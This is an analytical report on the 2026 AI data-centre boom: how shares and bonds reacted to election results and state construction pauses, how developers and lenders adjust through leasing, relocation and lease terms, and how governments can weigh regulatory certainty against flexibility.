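Debt also makes share prices a poor guide to how bad the news was. Suppose a neocloud has assets worth 100 and debts of 80, which leaves 20 for its shareholders. If news reduces the assets' value by 2, the shares lose 10%. A company with the same assets and no debt would lose 2%. CoreWeave's 10% falls on 4 and 5 November could therefore have come from fairly small changes in what investors expected it to earn.

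This makes neoclouds useful for judging who is vulnerable, but not for choosing between the two explanations, because slower building and weaker demand would both make their debts harder to repay.

### Overinvestment or regulation?

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that the crash came mostly from investors recognising that companies had built too much. They call blaming the election, as President Trump did when he cited the Democrats' "big Tuesday", a "curious rewriting of history". On 14 October, Gartner had estimated that AI infrastructure would bring in far less revenue by 2030 than companies would spend on it. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% soon afterwards, before the election, and those of other neoclouds fell by similar amounts.

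The timing of October's decline supports them. Rising interest rates can't explain it, since the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from about 5.3% on 6 October to 4.9% on 4 November, which would normally help technology shares. Some of the selling may still have been political. Investors knew which candidates wanted to pause data centres, and anyone who expected them to win could have sold before the vote.

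Their argument is much weaker for 5 November. Gartner's estimate was three weeks old by then, so it can't easily explain a loss of 5.5% in one day. It also doesn't explain why Vertiv and Vistra fell so far on the morning after the vote. MacCarthy and Klaus also cite Anthropic's lowering of the valuation it wanted for its share sale, from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Three days after their article appeared, Anthropic's shares began trading to what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) called a strong welcome.

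Several investors and analysts blamed the vote instead. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, thought the Democrats' victories in governors' races mattered most because they would slow construction. Simeon Wallis of Aprio Wealth Management pointed to uncertainty in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. He thought it had hit chip shares hardest because those shares had gained so much from the boom. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology, now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 rather than 2028 or 2029.

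These people were explaining a fall that had just happened, and a large election is an easy explanation. But their reasoning fits the first day's prices well, and Ives changed a specific forecast. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote combined the two views, describing the Democrats' victory as a possible obstacle to "an investment story already facing questions" about spending, returns and financing.

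That combination is the most plausible reading. When investors already doubt that a project will pay, a delay or added cost is more likely to turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a data centre costs 100. If investors expect it to be worth 130, restrictions that take 5 off its value still leave a gain of 25. If they have already lowered their estimate to 104, the same restrictions turn a gain of 4 into a loss of 1. The election could therefore have had a large effect in November partly because of what happened in October.

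### Were the restrictions worth $2.5 trillion?

Ives's forecasts allow a rough check. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned US data centres would never be built, and that up to 20% could face a much longer approval process. He still expected the industry's capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. If 10% of that spending disappeared, suppliers would lose $100 billion of sales a year. If half of those sales were profit, they would lose $50 billion of profit a year.

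Over five years, the lost profit comes to $250 billion, a tenth of the value the Nasdaq 100 lost on 5 November. If investors thought the loss was permanent and valued it at 25 times the yearly profit, it would be $1.25 trillion, or half the value lost that day. Both figures are probably too high, since much of the capital spending is for sites outside the United States and some companies would move projects instead of cancelling them.

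So restrictions on the scale Ives expected could explain part of that day's loss, but probably not most of it. Investors may have feared much tougher restrictions than he expected, including federal rules on AI models. They may also have sold because others were selling, or because the election prompted them to reconsider shares they already thought too expensive. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* attributed the fall to high valuations and slower data centre building.

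Share prices can't show how much of the political fear was about stricter rules and how much was about not knowing what the rules would be. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, had its largest increase since December 2024 on 5 November, but it usually jumps when shares fall sharply, so the increase may not reflect uncertainty about the rules. Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge thought investors were reacting to growing "headline" risks around AI, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026). Fear of more bad headlines is closer to uncertainty than to expecting a particular rule.

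### Prices and spending plans through early December

By 13 November the Nasdaq had recovered almost to its election-day level, although no state had withdrawn its promised restrictions, except that Texas's freeze on environmental permits ended that day. The index then fell again, though the election results had not changed, and on 19 November it closed lower than it had after the post-election sell-off. ABC News linked the decline to worries that the AI boom might be over.

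Buyers returned in late November. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that investors were still divided between looking for bargains and worrying about AI companies' costs, borrowing and returns. The Nasdaq was on course for its worst November since 2008. It rose again on 1 December, helped by a report that OpenAI had ambitious plans for revenue and investment, according to APA's *US-Börsen* (2026).

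Three days later the news about OpenAI was worse. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, so investors seem to have been worried about OpenAI and the companies that depend on it rather than about AI revenue in general.

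The Nasdaq closed that day 4.7% below its election-day level, but spending forecasts had hardly moved. Four weeks after the vote, Moody's still expected the largest cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion on capex in 2027. Ives expected a similar total, even after he lowered his outlook for later years. The hyperscalers had last given spending guidance in October, before the election, and normally update it with their quarterly results, next due around the end of January.

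If companies cut spending, where they cut will be better evidence of the reason than the November share prices. If they drop sites in Texas but build more abroad, restrictions are the likely reason. If they order fewer chips everywhere, doubt about revenue is more likely.

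## How companies and lenders change their plans

A developer that expects a pause or tougher conditions can start building immediately, wait, move the project, redesign it, lease space from someone else or give up. The choice depends mostly on how much it has already borrowed and who pays if the site opens late.

### Building now or waiting

By the November elections, it was too late to rush many new sites into opening in 2027. Morgan Stanley's analysts had said that a data centre due by the end of 2027 had to break ground by October 2026, according to a bond-by-bond analysis on the Chinese site Sina. Developers have already begun building roughly half of what they plan to open in 2027 and 2028, according to *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?* (Palihapitiya, 2026). The promised pauses cover only new approvals. A developer that hurries now is mostly protecting a site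 due in 2028.

Borrowing to build quickly has become more expensive. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds in September at 98.5 cents on the dollar, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported. It received about $35 million less than it has to repay, pays 7.875% interest, or $181 million a year, and agreed to repay the principal in instalments. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* called these terms big concessions. Connor Minnaar, who manages bond funds at Manulife, thought many companies cared more about opening capacity quickly than about the cost of borrowing. That is a simpler explanation for CleanSpark's hurry than an attempt to get ahead of new governors.

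Delay costs a developer little while it holds only an option on land, but much more once it has borrowed. Two bonds totaling $8.39 billion finance a 400-megawatt site for Nvidia in Nevada, and each quarter of delay costs about $130 million in interest.

Some of the clearest examples of waiting so far come from lenders. The investment manager Jay Bala expected most banks and credit investors to "take a wait and see approach" to the new Congress, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported that Oliver Chambers of Clark Capital thought borrowing could start 2027 more slowly but expected companies to build as many data centres in the end. If he is right, much of the missing investment will only be delayed.

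A company that drops a bond sale may still build by borrowing another way. In October, Nebius dropped a plan to sell junk bonds (bonds from borrowers with low credit ratings) but took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets, partly to develop data centres and buy chips.

### Moving to another state or country

On 20 November President Trump suggested that projects unwelcome in California or Texas could go to energy-producing states such as West Virginia, according to Yicai. Allianz Trade expects some of the capacity due in 2028 to move to friendlier states or be delayed. Denny Fish of the fund manager Janus Henderson thinks the locations are now in question. None of the three names a project that has moved.

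A developer that moves gives up its place in the queue for power and has to find land, commission new studies and face another public hearing. If the new site gets power a year later than the old one would have, moving delays the project more than waiting out a seven-month pause. West Virginia is also in the PJM market, where data centres are already pushing up prices. Moving is easiest for a developer that has bought only an option on land, or for a hyperscaler that already has power at another site.

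Meta's president said after the election that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad, but few places could host much of the American construction. Malaysia, one of the fastest-growing markets, has almost 1 GW of data centres running, 2 GW under construction and about 3 GW planned. Even if projects leaving the United States could use all 5 GW of the unfinished capacity, that would be less than a third of the 18 GW due in Texas in 2028. Cedric Chehab of the research firm BMI says data centres already take about 70% of Malaysia's new generating capacity, up from 20% a few years ago, and thinks Indonesia and Vietnam face even harder grid upgrades.

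The Gulf states have plenty of gas and capital, but their grids are under the most strain in summer, when data centres also need the most cooling. Chehab expects South-East Asia to keep attracting international technology investors until the political situation in the Middle East is clearer.

Companies would build some foreign data centres whatever happened in Texas. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, long before the elections. More than 100 countries require companies to keep some data inside the country, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a guide from the law firm A&O Shearman. The European Union also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits. A new site in Frankfurt or Johor is therefore weak evidence that a company has abandoned one in America.

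Trump also threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with huge taxes or penalties. He admitted he had not fully discussed the idea with his team, and by 22 November there was no order or tax rate. The threat could still affect companies' decisions. Suppose a company would gain $300 million by moving a $10 billion site abroad instead of waiting out a pause at home. If it sees a 10% chance of a penalty equal to 30% of the site's cost, the expected penalty is also $300 million, and it has no reason to move. But the threat doesn't help the company get the site approved at home, so it may wait.

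### Changing the design

A developer can sometimes win approval by bringing its own power, paying more towards the grid or sharing money with residents.

*On-site power* can avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but it needs fuel, equipment and permits. Oracle's New Mexico campus, which still needed a pipeline after the switch to fuel cells, will probably open at least a year and a half late. The electricity may also cost more than grid power. An extra 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $260 million a year for a one-gigawatt campus running at full power. A developer that needs its own plant only until the grid connection arrives would pay the extra cost for a shorter time.

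Payments towards the grid cost speculative developers the most. Under the AEP Ohio terms, a data centre that reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses 600 has to pay for 850. If each megawatt costs $100,000 a year, that adds $25 million a year. A data centre that uses 90% of what it reserved pays nothing extra. Such terms can also shorten the wait for developers that stay. Jefferies' *Data Centers Face Growing Policy Headwinds* noted in early 2026 that queues for power have begun to shrink in several regions with stricter connection rules.

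*Help with household bills* seems affordable for a large company. Microsoft promised in January to cover the extra electricity costs that its data centres cause for local consumers. Under the Texas projection described earlier, which is probably too high, each household's bill would rise by $18 a month if developers built 38.9 GW. Covering that increase for ten million households would cost about $2.2 billion a year, or $56 million per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt campus that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $700 million a year on electricity, so compensating households would raise its power bill by about 8%. Compensating businesses as well would cost more.

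*Community agreements* can be cheaper than a long delay. Trump has called on developers to pay communities directly. Paying $20 million a year for ten years costs about $123 million in today's money at a 10% discount rate. In the earlier $10 billion example, a month's delay costs about $11 million if the developer has spent nothing and $27 million if it has spent $2 billion. The payments are therefore worth making if they prevent a delay of at least about 11 months in the first case or five months in the second. But an agreement with a town doesn't bind the governor, so a statewide freeze could still stop the project.

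### Leasing from someone else, or giving up

A hyperscaler can let another company borrow the money and build its data centers. In July, BlackRock was marketing more than $12 billion of bonds through a joint venture for Meta's one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Investors wanted yields above 7%, according to Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026). Nine months earlier, investors had financed a $27 billion Meta project in Louisiana on generous terms.

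Leasing protects Meta's cash, but the site still needs its permits, and Meta will probably pay some of the higher interest through its rent. A company avoids the permit problem altogether only by leasing a data centre that is already open, and in late 2026 it has to queue for one.

Cancellations are hard to count because trackers often combine them with delays. Jefferies cited 25 projects that developers had "cancelled or postponed" in one month of early 2026, 56% more than the month before. At the time, the Prince William Digital Gateway, one of the largest data center campuses proposed in the country, was on hold but not cancelled. A Virginia court had barred construction until judges resolved several lawsuits.

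Developers abandon projects most easily when they have committed little money. Many withdrew their requests for power when AEP Ohio asked them to commit to paying for it. A developer that has borrowed billions and begun construction is more likely to look for another tenant or a buyer than to abandon the project.

### Who pays when the law changes

The lease determines who loses money first if a new rule delays a data centre. In the table, the rule delays the power supply, and the developer has already borrowed to build.

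| Term in the contract | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|
| Rent starts when the site has power | The developer, which owes interest but receives no rent |
| Rent starts when the shell is finished | The tenant, which pays for a building it can't use |
| The tenant may leave after a deadline | The developer, then its lenders if it can't find another tenant |
| Another company guarantees the rent | The guarantor, if the tenant owes rent and can't pay |

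The developer Galaxy issued a $3.51 billion bond at 9.875% to build a 260-megawatt site for CoreWeave in Lubbock, Texas, so it owes about $87 million in interest each quarter. If CoreWeave owes no rent until the site is ready, a six-month delay costs Galaxy about $173 million. If rent starts when the shell is finished, CoreWeave would have to pay for a building that isn't yet earning it anything.

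Bond buyers rarely have the stronger protection, in which rent starts when the developer delivers the building shell, whether or not power is available. Morgan Stanley tracks 20 data centre junk bonds worth $45.6 billion, and only one has this protection. Developers had delivered 468 of the 4,063 megawatts that these bonds finance. Barclays found that only four of 27 data centre bonds, across all credit ratings, had a definite date for rent to start.

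Tenants may also argue that a delay excuses them from their obligations. After the power supply for its New Mexico campus was delayed, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim for relief because of events outside a company's control. People familiar with the $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would still owe the rent, according to Wallstreetcn. But one banker thought the notice could lead some banks to ask for stronger protection in later deals.

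A change in the law can also make a data centre more expensive without delaying it. Many leases pass the cost of electricity on to the tenant, so those tenants would pay any new tax on power. A rule that requires new equipment is more likely to cause a dispute. A&O Shearman reports that contracts increasingly specify how the parties will split the cost of a legal change and who approves the budget. It advises companies not to promise to comply with every rule. Some duties, such as the cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure, stay with the operator regardless of the lease.

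Data center delays can hurt neoclouds both as tenants and as suppliers. If a neocloud's lease sets a fixed date for rent to start, it has to pay its landlord from that date even if it can't yet serve its own customers. Otherwise, it pays no rent during the delay but may still lose customers. Chipmakers often guarantee a neocloud's lease payments, but a guarantee helps lenders only if rent is due. Lenders have begun to check when large customers can reduce or end their commitments, according to Reuters.

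### How much more do data centre projects pay to borrow?

Palihapitiya reports that median credit spreads on data centre project bonds rose by 1.18 percentage points in the three months to 2 December, compared with 0.15 points for the four largest hyperscalers. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the same figures, citing a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. The last column applies each increase to $8 billion of new debt.

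| Borrower | Rise in spread (percentage points) | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.78 | $142 million |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 | $94 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 | $24 million |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | $12 million |

A rise of this size lowers the return to a project's owners but does not necessarily stop the project. Suppose a $10 billion project earns 12% a year and its owners borrow $8 billion at 9%. After interest they keep $480 million, a return of 24% on their own $2 billion. If the interest rate rises by 1.18 points, they keep $386 million, or 19%. If it rises to 12%, their return falls to 12%, the same as the project's, even though they take the first losses. Wallstreetcn reports that borrowing costs for some projects are approaching that point.

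Replacing a bank loan with private credit can raise borrowing costs by more than the recent rise in spreads has. Private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank construction loan, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. On $8 billion of debt, that is $120 million to $160 million a year. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing in credit markets to grow by about 31% in 2027, to $685 billion, with nearly all the increase coming from private credit. This shift could raise the average project's borrowing costs even if spreads stop rising.

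### Did politics make the debt more expensive?

Much of the change began before the vote. Investors were demanding more than 7% in El Paso in July, before Texas ordered its audit. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September they were cautious about AI bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that by mid-October financiers openly doubted that the spending could pay off. Reuters attributed the later fall in bond prices to the same doubts.

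Lenders had also already bought a lot of AI debt. Goldman Sachs had forecast $250 billion of hyperscaler borrowing for 2026, and the total reached $296 billion by early November. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said debt investors' "books have become full". A lender that has reached its limit for one industry may turn down a project even if it has all its permits.

Palihapitiya notes that the spread on bonds for a Texas site leased to Amazon rose four times as much as the spread on the hyperscalers' own bonds. That would be about 0.6 points, only half the rise for the median project. If the elections were the main cause, spreads should have risen most for sites in Texas. Amazon's strength as a tenant may have hidden some political risk, but a Texas location alone clearly didn't make a bond unattractive.

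In a similar example from Sina's analysis, the Galaxy bond in Texas fell from 97 to 90.75 cents on the dollar between 28 September and early November. A bond for a site in Oklahoma, where the governor's party didn't change, fell from 91.75 to 84.25 cents. The Oklahoma site is due in October 2028, seven months after Galaxy's, so investors may have worried more about the long wait than about politics.

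Bonds that depend on the same tenant also suggest that lenders worry more about unfinished buildings than about local politics. In late September, a bond for a CoreWeave site already in operation yielded about 3.8 percentage points less than CoreWeave's own unsecured debt, while Galaxy's bond, for an unfinished site leased to CoreWeave, yielded only about 2 points less. The unfinished site therefore paid about 1.8 points more. The gap was only about 0.35 points between bonds for two sites leased to Oracle, one in Loudoun County, Virginia, where officials are restricting data centres, and the other in North Dakota. Each comparison uses only two bonds, which also differ in other ways.

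Sina also lists seven bonds in a danger zone and finds that their prices fell almost four times as much as the others'. That comparison is partly circular, because the size of the price fall was one of the four criteria for the list.

The elections probably contributed too. Barclays' credit analysts said after the vote that permit delays had become a more tangible risk. Nine of the 20 junk bonds finance only sites in states where Democrats had just won the governorship from Republicans. Political delay is also hard to separate from construction risk, because a pause can hurt only a site that still needs approval.

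### Less investment, or the same investment by larger companies?

Uncertain rules favour companies with enough money to wait. A hyperscaler can pay for studies, deposits and lawyers in several states at once and build wherever it gets approval first. A small developer may have one site and one tenant. A $100 million deposit is a day or two's cash flow for a hyperscaler, but could be most of a small developer's own money.

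Suppose hyperscalers plan 80 data centres and smaller companies plan 20. New rules lead the smaller companies to cancel eight, and hyperscalers build five extra to serve the customers left without space. Total construction falls from 100 to 97, while the hyperscalers' share rises from 80% to 88%. Someone who looked only at the hyperscalers would think the rules had increased investment.

In late 2026, investment is probably shifting between companies more than it is falling overall. BMI expects global hyperscaler capex to grow from just under $1 trillion in 2026 to about $1.4 trillion in 2027. Fitch Ratings expects American investment in computer hardware and software to grow by 12% to 13%, only slightly less than in 2026. Small companies had been growing quickly until credit tightened. Developers and neoclouds raised $37 billion of junk bonds for American data centres by mid-October, more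 than four times the 2025 total, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026). That growth will be hard to repeat at the interest rates investors now demand, although doubts about AI revenue are at least as responsible for those rates as regulation is.

Size alone doesn't protect a company. Oracle is much larger than most developers, but its spreads rose more than the median project's because its debt is high relative to the cash it generates. Alphabet, by contrast, received £9.5 billion of orders in February for a £1 billion 100-year bond. Companies with both size and cash are best placed to gain from uncertain rules, but even they depend on smaller developers such as CleanSpark for some of their sites.

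### Common mistakes in estimating the damage

Several errors make the effect of regulation look larger or smaller than it is:

- Counting a move as a cancellation. If a developer drops a one-gigawatt site in Texas and builds the same site in Oklahoma, Texas loses one gigawatt and the country loses none, apart from the delay.
- Treating a switch to leasing as a fall in investment. If Meta leases a campus instead of building it, its reported capex may fall while another company spends the same money. Adding Meta's future rent to the builder's spending makes the opposite mistake and counts the campus twice.
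- Applying today's spreads to old debt. A company that has sold a fixed-rate bond pays no more interest when the bond's price falls. It pays the higher rate only when it borrows again.
- Counting the same risk twice. Suppose a project will be worth 130 in three years, with a 20% chance that a pause reduces this to 100. The expected value is 124, or 93.2 today at a 10% discount rate. An analyst who then raises the rate to 12% because of the pause gets 88.3. The pause costs 4.5 in today's money, and the higher rate takes off another 4.9 for the same risk. A higher rate makes sense only if investors want extra compensation for bearing the risk, for example because pauses tend to come when their other investments are also losing money.
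- Reading a bond's whole spread as fear. If a bond has a 2% chance of default each year and lenders would lose 60% of their money, they need about 1.2 percentage points just to cover the average loss. That is about as large as the recent rise for data centre projects, so a small increase in expected defaults could explain all of it.

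## Whether to fix rules early or keep them flexible

A government that wants data centres built soon can remove companies' reason to wait by promising what its rules will be for years ahead. But it then has to keep that promise even if AI turns out to be more dangerous, or more expensive for the public, than anyone expected.

### What certainty costs the government

Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, work out how much certainty a government should offer. In their opening example, building costs a company 6 and earns it 1 in each of two periods, so it won't build without a subsidy. Each unit of subsidy costs the government either 1 or 2, depending on the state of its budget, and both are equally likely. The example runs in four steps:

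1. The government commits to one subsidy for the cheap case and another for the expensive case.
2. The company builds or waits.
3. Everyone learns which case it is.
4. A company that waited decides whether to build, and the government pays.

A company that builds early needs a subsidy of 4 to break even, while one that builds late needs 5 because it has missed a period of earnings.

The government's cheapest plan is to pay 8 in the cheap case and nothing in the expensive one. The average payment of 4 just covers the cost of building early, so the company gains nothing on average. If the company instead waits to see which case it is and builds only if it will get the 8, it has a 50% chance of gaining 3. To stop it waiting, the government has to pay less in the cheap case and more in the expensive one.

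| Subsidy in the cheap and expensive cases | Average cost to the government | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0, only if it builds early | 4 | Builds early |
| 8 and 0, whenever it builds | 4 | Waits, and builds half the time |
| 5 and 3, whenever it builds | 5.5 | Builds early |
| 4 and 4, whenever it builds | 6 | Builds early |

The government therefore loses 1.5 by providing certainty, and it would lose another 0.5 for no benefit if it fixed the subsidy completely. The best promise is a subsidy that still varies with events, but by less than the government would like.

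Whether the government should pay for certainty depends on the public's gain from the investment, V. Getting the company to build early is worth V − 5.5. Letting the company wait and offering 5 in the cheap case only is worth (V − 5)/2, so early commitment is better when V is more than 6. If the government could reserve the subsidy for early builders, it would be worth getting them to build early whenever V was more than 4.

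In a model with more periods, bad news can arrive at any time, and Choi and colleagues find that the promise should be most generous if the bad news arrives soon after the company builds. A single announcement is enough if the company's reason to wait grows over time, for example because news arrives slowly, and the government can then wait a while before making it. News about AI arrives quickly, so one announcement is less likely to be enough.

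### How well the model fits AI

The example also applies to how strict the rules are. In that case, the subsidy stands for leniency, and its cost stands for the harm that leniency causes. To get companies to build early, the government has to stay fairly lenient even if AI proves dangerous.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI well. A data centre is hard to undo, and companies and officials learn about the technology as they go. But the model assumes that both sides learn the same things at the same time, while an AI lab usually knows more about its own systems than any regulator does. It also assumes that a company can wait without losing business to a rival, which hyperscalers mostly can't do. A government might therefore give up flexibility to offer them certainty when they would have built without it.

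Choi and colleagues also assume that the government can't treat early and late investors differently. That is realistic for electricity rates or rules on AI models, which usually apply to everyone, but not for building permits, where grandfathering treats early investors differently from late ones.

The least realistic assumption is that the government always keeps its promise. In the expensive case, which the promise is meant to cover, the subsidy of 3 costs the government 6, and it could save all of that by breaking the promise once the company has built. A company that expects this won't build early, because it would lose 1.5 on average.

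Choi and colleagues cite an estimate, commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce, that policy uncertainty lowered business investment by $202 billion in 2025. But they regard the right amount of certainty as an open question, and the model doesn't show that governments offer too little.

### Tools between a fixed rule and a free hand

| Tool | What investors gain | What the government gives up | How it can fail |
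|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions instead of a pause | A cost they can budget for | The power to refuse projects that meet the terms | Officials prescribe methods that go out of date |
| Grandfathering | Protection for projects already begun | The power to correct early projects | Companies rush, or courts disagree about who qualifies |
| Fixed review dates | Several years of known rules | A quick response between reviews | The rule lapses because legislators can't agree |
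| Duties triggered by stated events | Warning of when rules will tighten | Freedom to choose the moment | The trigger measures the wrong thing |
| One national rule | One set of requirements | The chance to compare different states' rules | One mistake affects the whole country |

Conditions on very large electricity customers are spreading quickly. Truth on the Market cites a count of at least 38 special tariffs for these customers, 30 introduced in 2025 and early 2026. It argues that deposits, minimum payments and construction deadlines separate serious projects from speculative ones, while a freeze stops both. Regulators need a filter like this in Texas, where only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans.

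Conditions can also become stricter over time. Pennsylvania's standards were voluntary at first, and developers that met them got tax breaks and faster permits. The standards covered labour terms, power sources and costs to neighbours. Truth on the Market warned in August that the voluntary scheme could become a blueprint for regulation, and the governor imposed stricter requirements that month.

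*Grandfathering* is the cheapest tool in the model because it rewards only early builders. In practice, people disagree about which projects count as started. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's guide, describes a developer's lawsuit against Chatham County, North Carolina. The developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it, and that a later moratorium can't take away its right to build. Leaving out an exemption can also block a whole law. According to Brookings, Maine's governor vetoed the statewide ban because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support.

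An exemption from a building pause also doesn't cover how a site operates. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reports that a bill on hold during New York's pause could affect existing data centres by requiring large ones to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

Review dates work best when the rule stays in force unless legislators change it. The wind tax credit expired unless Congress renewed it, so a deadlock was enough to stop construction. A pause on building is safer if it ends by default. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises local governments to set a clear end date, and notes that state laws often allow a year at most. But an end date doesn't guarantee that building will resume. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later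 banned those above 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

*Triggers* let a government promise to change its policy only for stated reasons. Choi and colleagues give the example of a US clean electricity credit that phases out once the country's emissions from electricity fall below a set level. An AI law could similarly require extra testing once models reach a certain level of hacking ability. Companies can plan for this only if they know the threshold, but the tests behind the June executive order are classified. If a threshold is public, developers could avoid the rule by staying just below it, such as by applying for 49 megawatts in New York, where the pause starts at 50.

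*One national rule* would replace a confusing mixture of state rules. McGuireWoods counts more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first part of 2026. But a national rule would also concentrate risk. Suppose a company has a project in each of five states, and each state independently has a 20% chance of pausing construction next year. On average, one project would be paused, and the chance of all five being paused is about 1 in 3,000. If Congress decides for the whole country and the chance of a pause is still 20%, the average is the same, but the chance of all five being paused rises to 20%. A lender would probably find that harder to accept than the extra paperwork of following different state rules.

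### Few rules can still mean a lot of uncertainty

In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would not write national environmental rules for the AI industry. McGuireWoods, which advises developers, says this gives states more flexibility but raises costs and uncertainty for companies that build in several states. Environmental groups have sued some data centre operators under the Clean Air Act over their backup generators. The agency's decision doesn't stop states from writing their own rules or private groups from suing under existing ones.

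A promise of light regulation may also not last through an accident or an election. The Trump administration favoured light rules, yet it stopped two of Anthropic's models in June. Analysts expected more scrutiny of AI companies after the midterms, according to *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026).

Stricter rules can therefore be worth more to an investor if they are more likely to last. Suppose a data centre that takes three years to build is worth 130 under light rules, 122 under moderate ones and 80 under harsh ones. If light rules have a 10% chance each year of being replaced by harsh ones, the project is worth about 116 on average. If moderate rules have a 2% chance, it is worth almost 120. But moderate rules are better only if they bring the yearly chance of harsh rules below about 4.6%. Nobody has shown that they would, and Ohio's early rules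 didn't prevent calls for a pause.

Some government commitments are harder to reverse than others. A governor can usually withdraw an executive order alone, while repealing a federal law takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. The sponsors of the draft three-year override of state AI laws argued that policy lasts only if both parties write it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Contracts are stronger still, because a company can sue if the other side breaks one. A long-term agreement with a utility may protect a developer better than a politician's pledge to keep utility rates stable.

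Companies can also make future rules more predictable by adopting good standards now. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Pringle that large investors should set conditions before they pay for a data centre, and that companies should then show they have met them. He predicts that once these practices are established, the government will require everyone to follow them. If he is right, a company that adopts good standards early is less likely to have to rebuild later.

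### Override, safety rules or a pause?

Supporters of a federal override want to stop states from setting fixed rules before anyone understands the technology. Truth on the Market makes a similar argument about data centres, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. It argues that because no official or company knows the best way to power a data centre in 2035, it is better to let many companies experiment and bear the losses from their own mistakes than to impose a mandate, which would spread the losses from one wrong forecast to everyone.

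Uncertainty about the right rule is a good argument against detailed early rules, but a weaker one for a federal override of state laws. Policymakers should learn more if 50 states try different rules than if states are barred from trying. An override makes more sense for limits on releasing a model, because one large state could in practice decide for everyone. State leaders fear that they would lose the power to prevent AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

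People who want binding safety rules now think AI may cause harm before regulators know how best to prevent it. When the draft override appeared, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported. Early rules can also help regulators learn, for example by making companies report incidents. But legislators may set deadlines before anyone knows how to meet them, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk AI, which it then postponed.

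Others want to stop building large AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for this national pause in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also supports a national pause, but with a time limit. It argues that local pauses push developers into places with weaker rules. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved just across the state line, where it affected the same residents.

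The finance professor Jeremy Siegel also expects projects to move, but he finds this reassuring. If one community rejects a data centre, he thinks another will welcome the jobs and taxes. He is right if the harm stays local, but if a data centre raises prices across a regional power market, moving it to the next county doesn't help the people who objected.

A serious flaw in the Sanders bill is that nobody can say when the pause would end. Anyone who wanted it to last would have a reason to block the law that would end it. Companies couldn't plan around it, since Congress has debated AI laws for years without passing a comprehensive one. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little support in July. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has since called for a national pause, and he would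 normally become the committee's chair in January. Trump could still veto a bill.

### Are pauses a substitute for oversight?

Brookings argues that a pause achieves little by itself. It may calm residents for a while, but it doesn't affect data centres already running or under construction, or reduce demand for computing. Unless officials use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate with them, the same dispute returns when the pause ends. Brookings would prefer reporting requirements, enforceable protection for electricity customers and agreements that benefit the community.

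The best reply is that waiting can be valuable to a town too, because it often can't take back a permit once a developer has relied on it. Suppose a data centre will bring a town a benefit of 10 if the local water supply can cope, which is 70% likely, and a loss of 15 if it can't. Approving the project now is worth 2.5 on average. If a six-month study can settle whether the supply will cope, the town can wait and approve the project only if it will, which is worth 7 on average before counting the delay. Without a pause, the developer might secure its rights before the study is finished.

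But the same example supports Brookings. If the town learns nothing during the six months, it has only delayed a decision worth 2.5. The study leaves the town worse off if the chance that the developer will leave in the meantime is more than about 64%.

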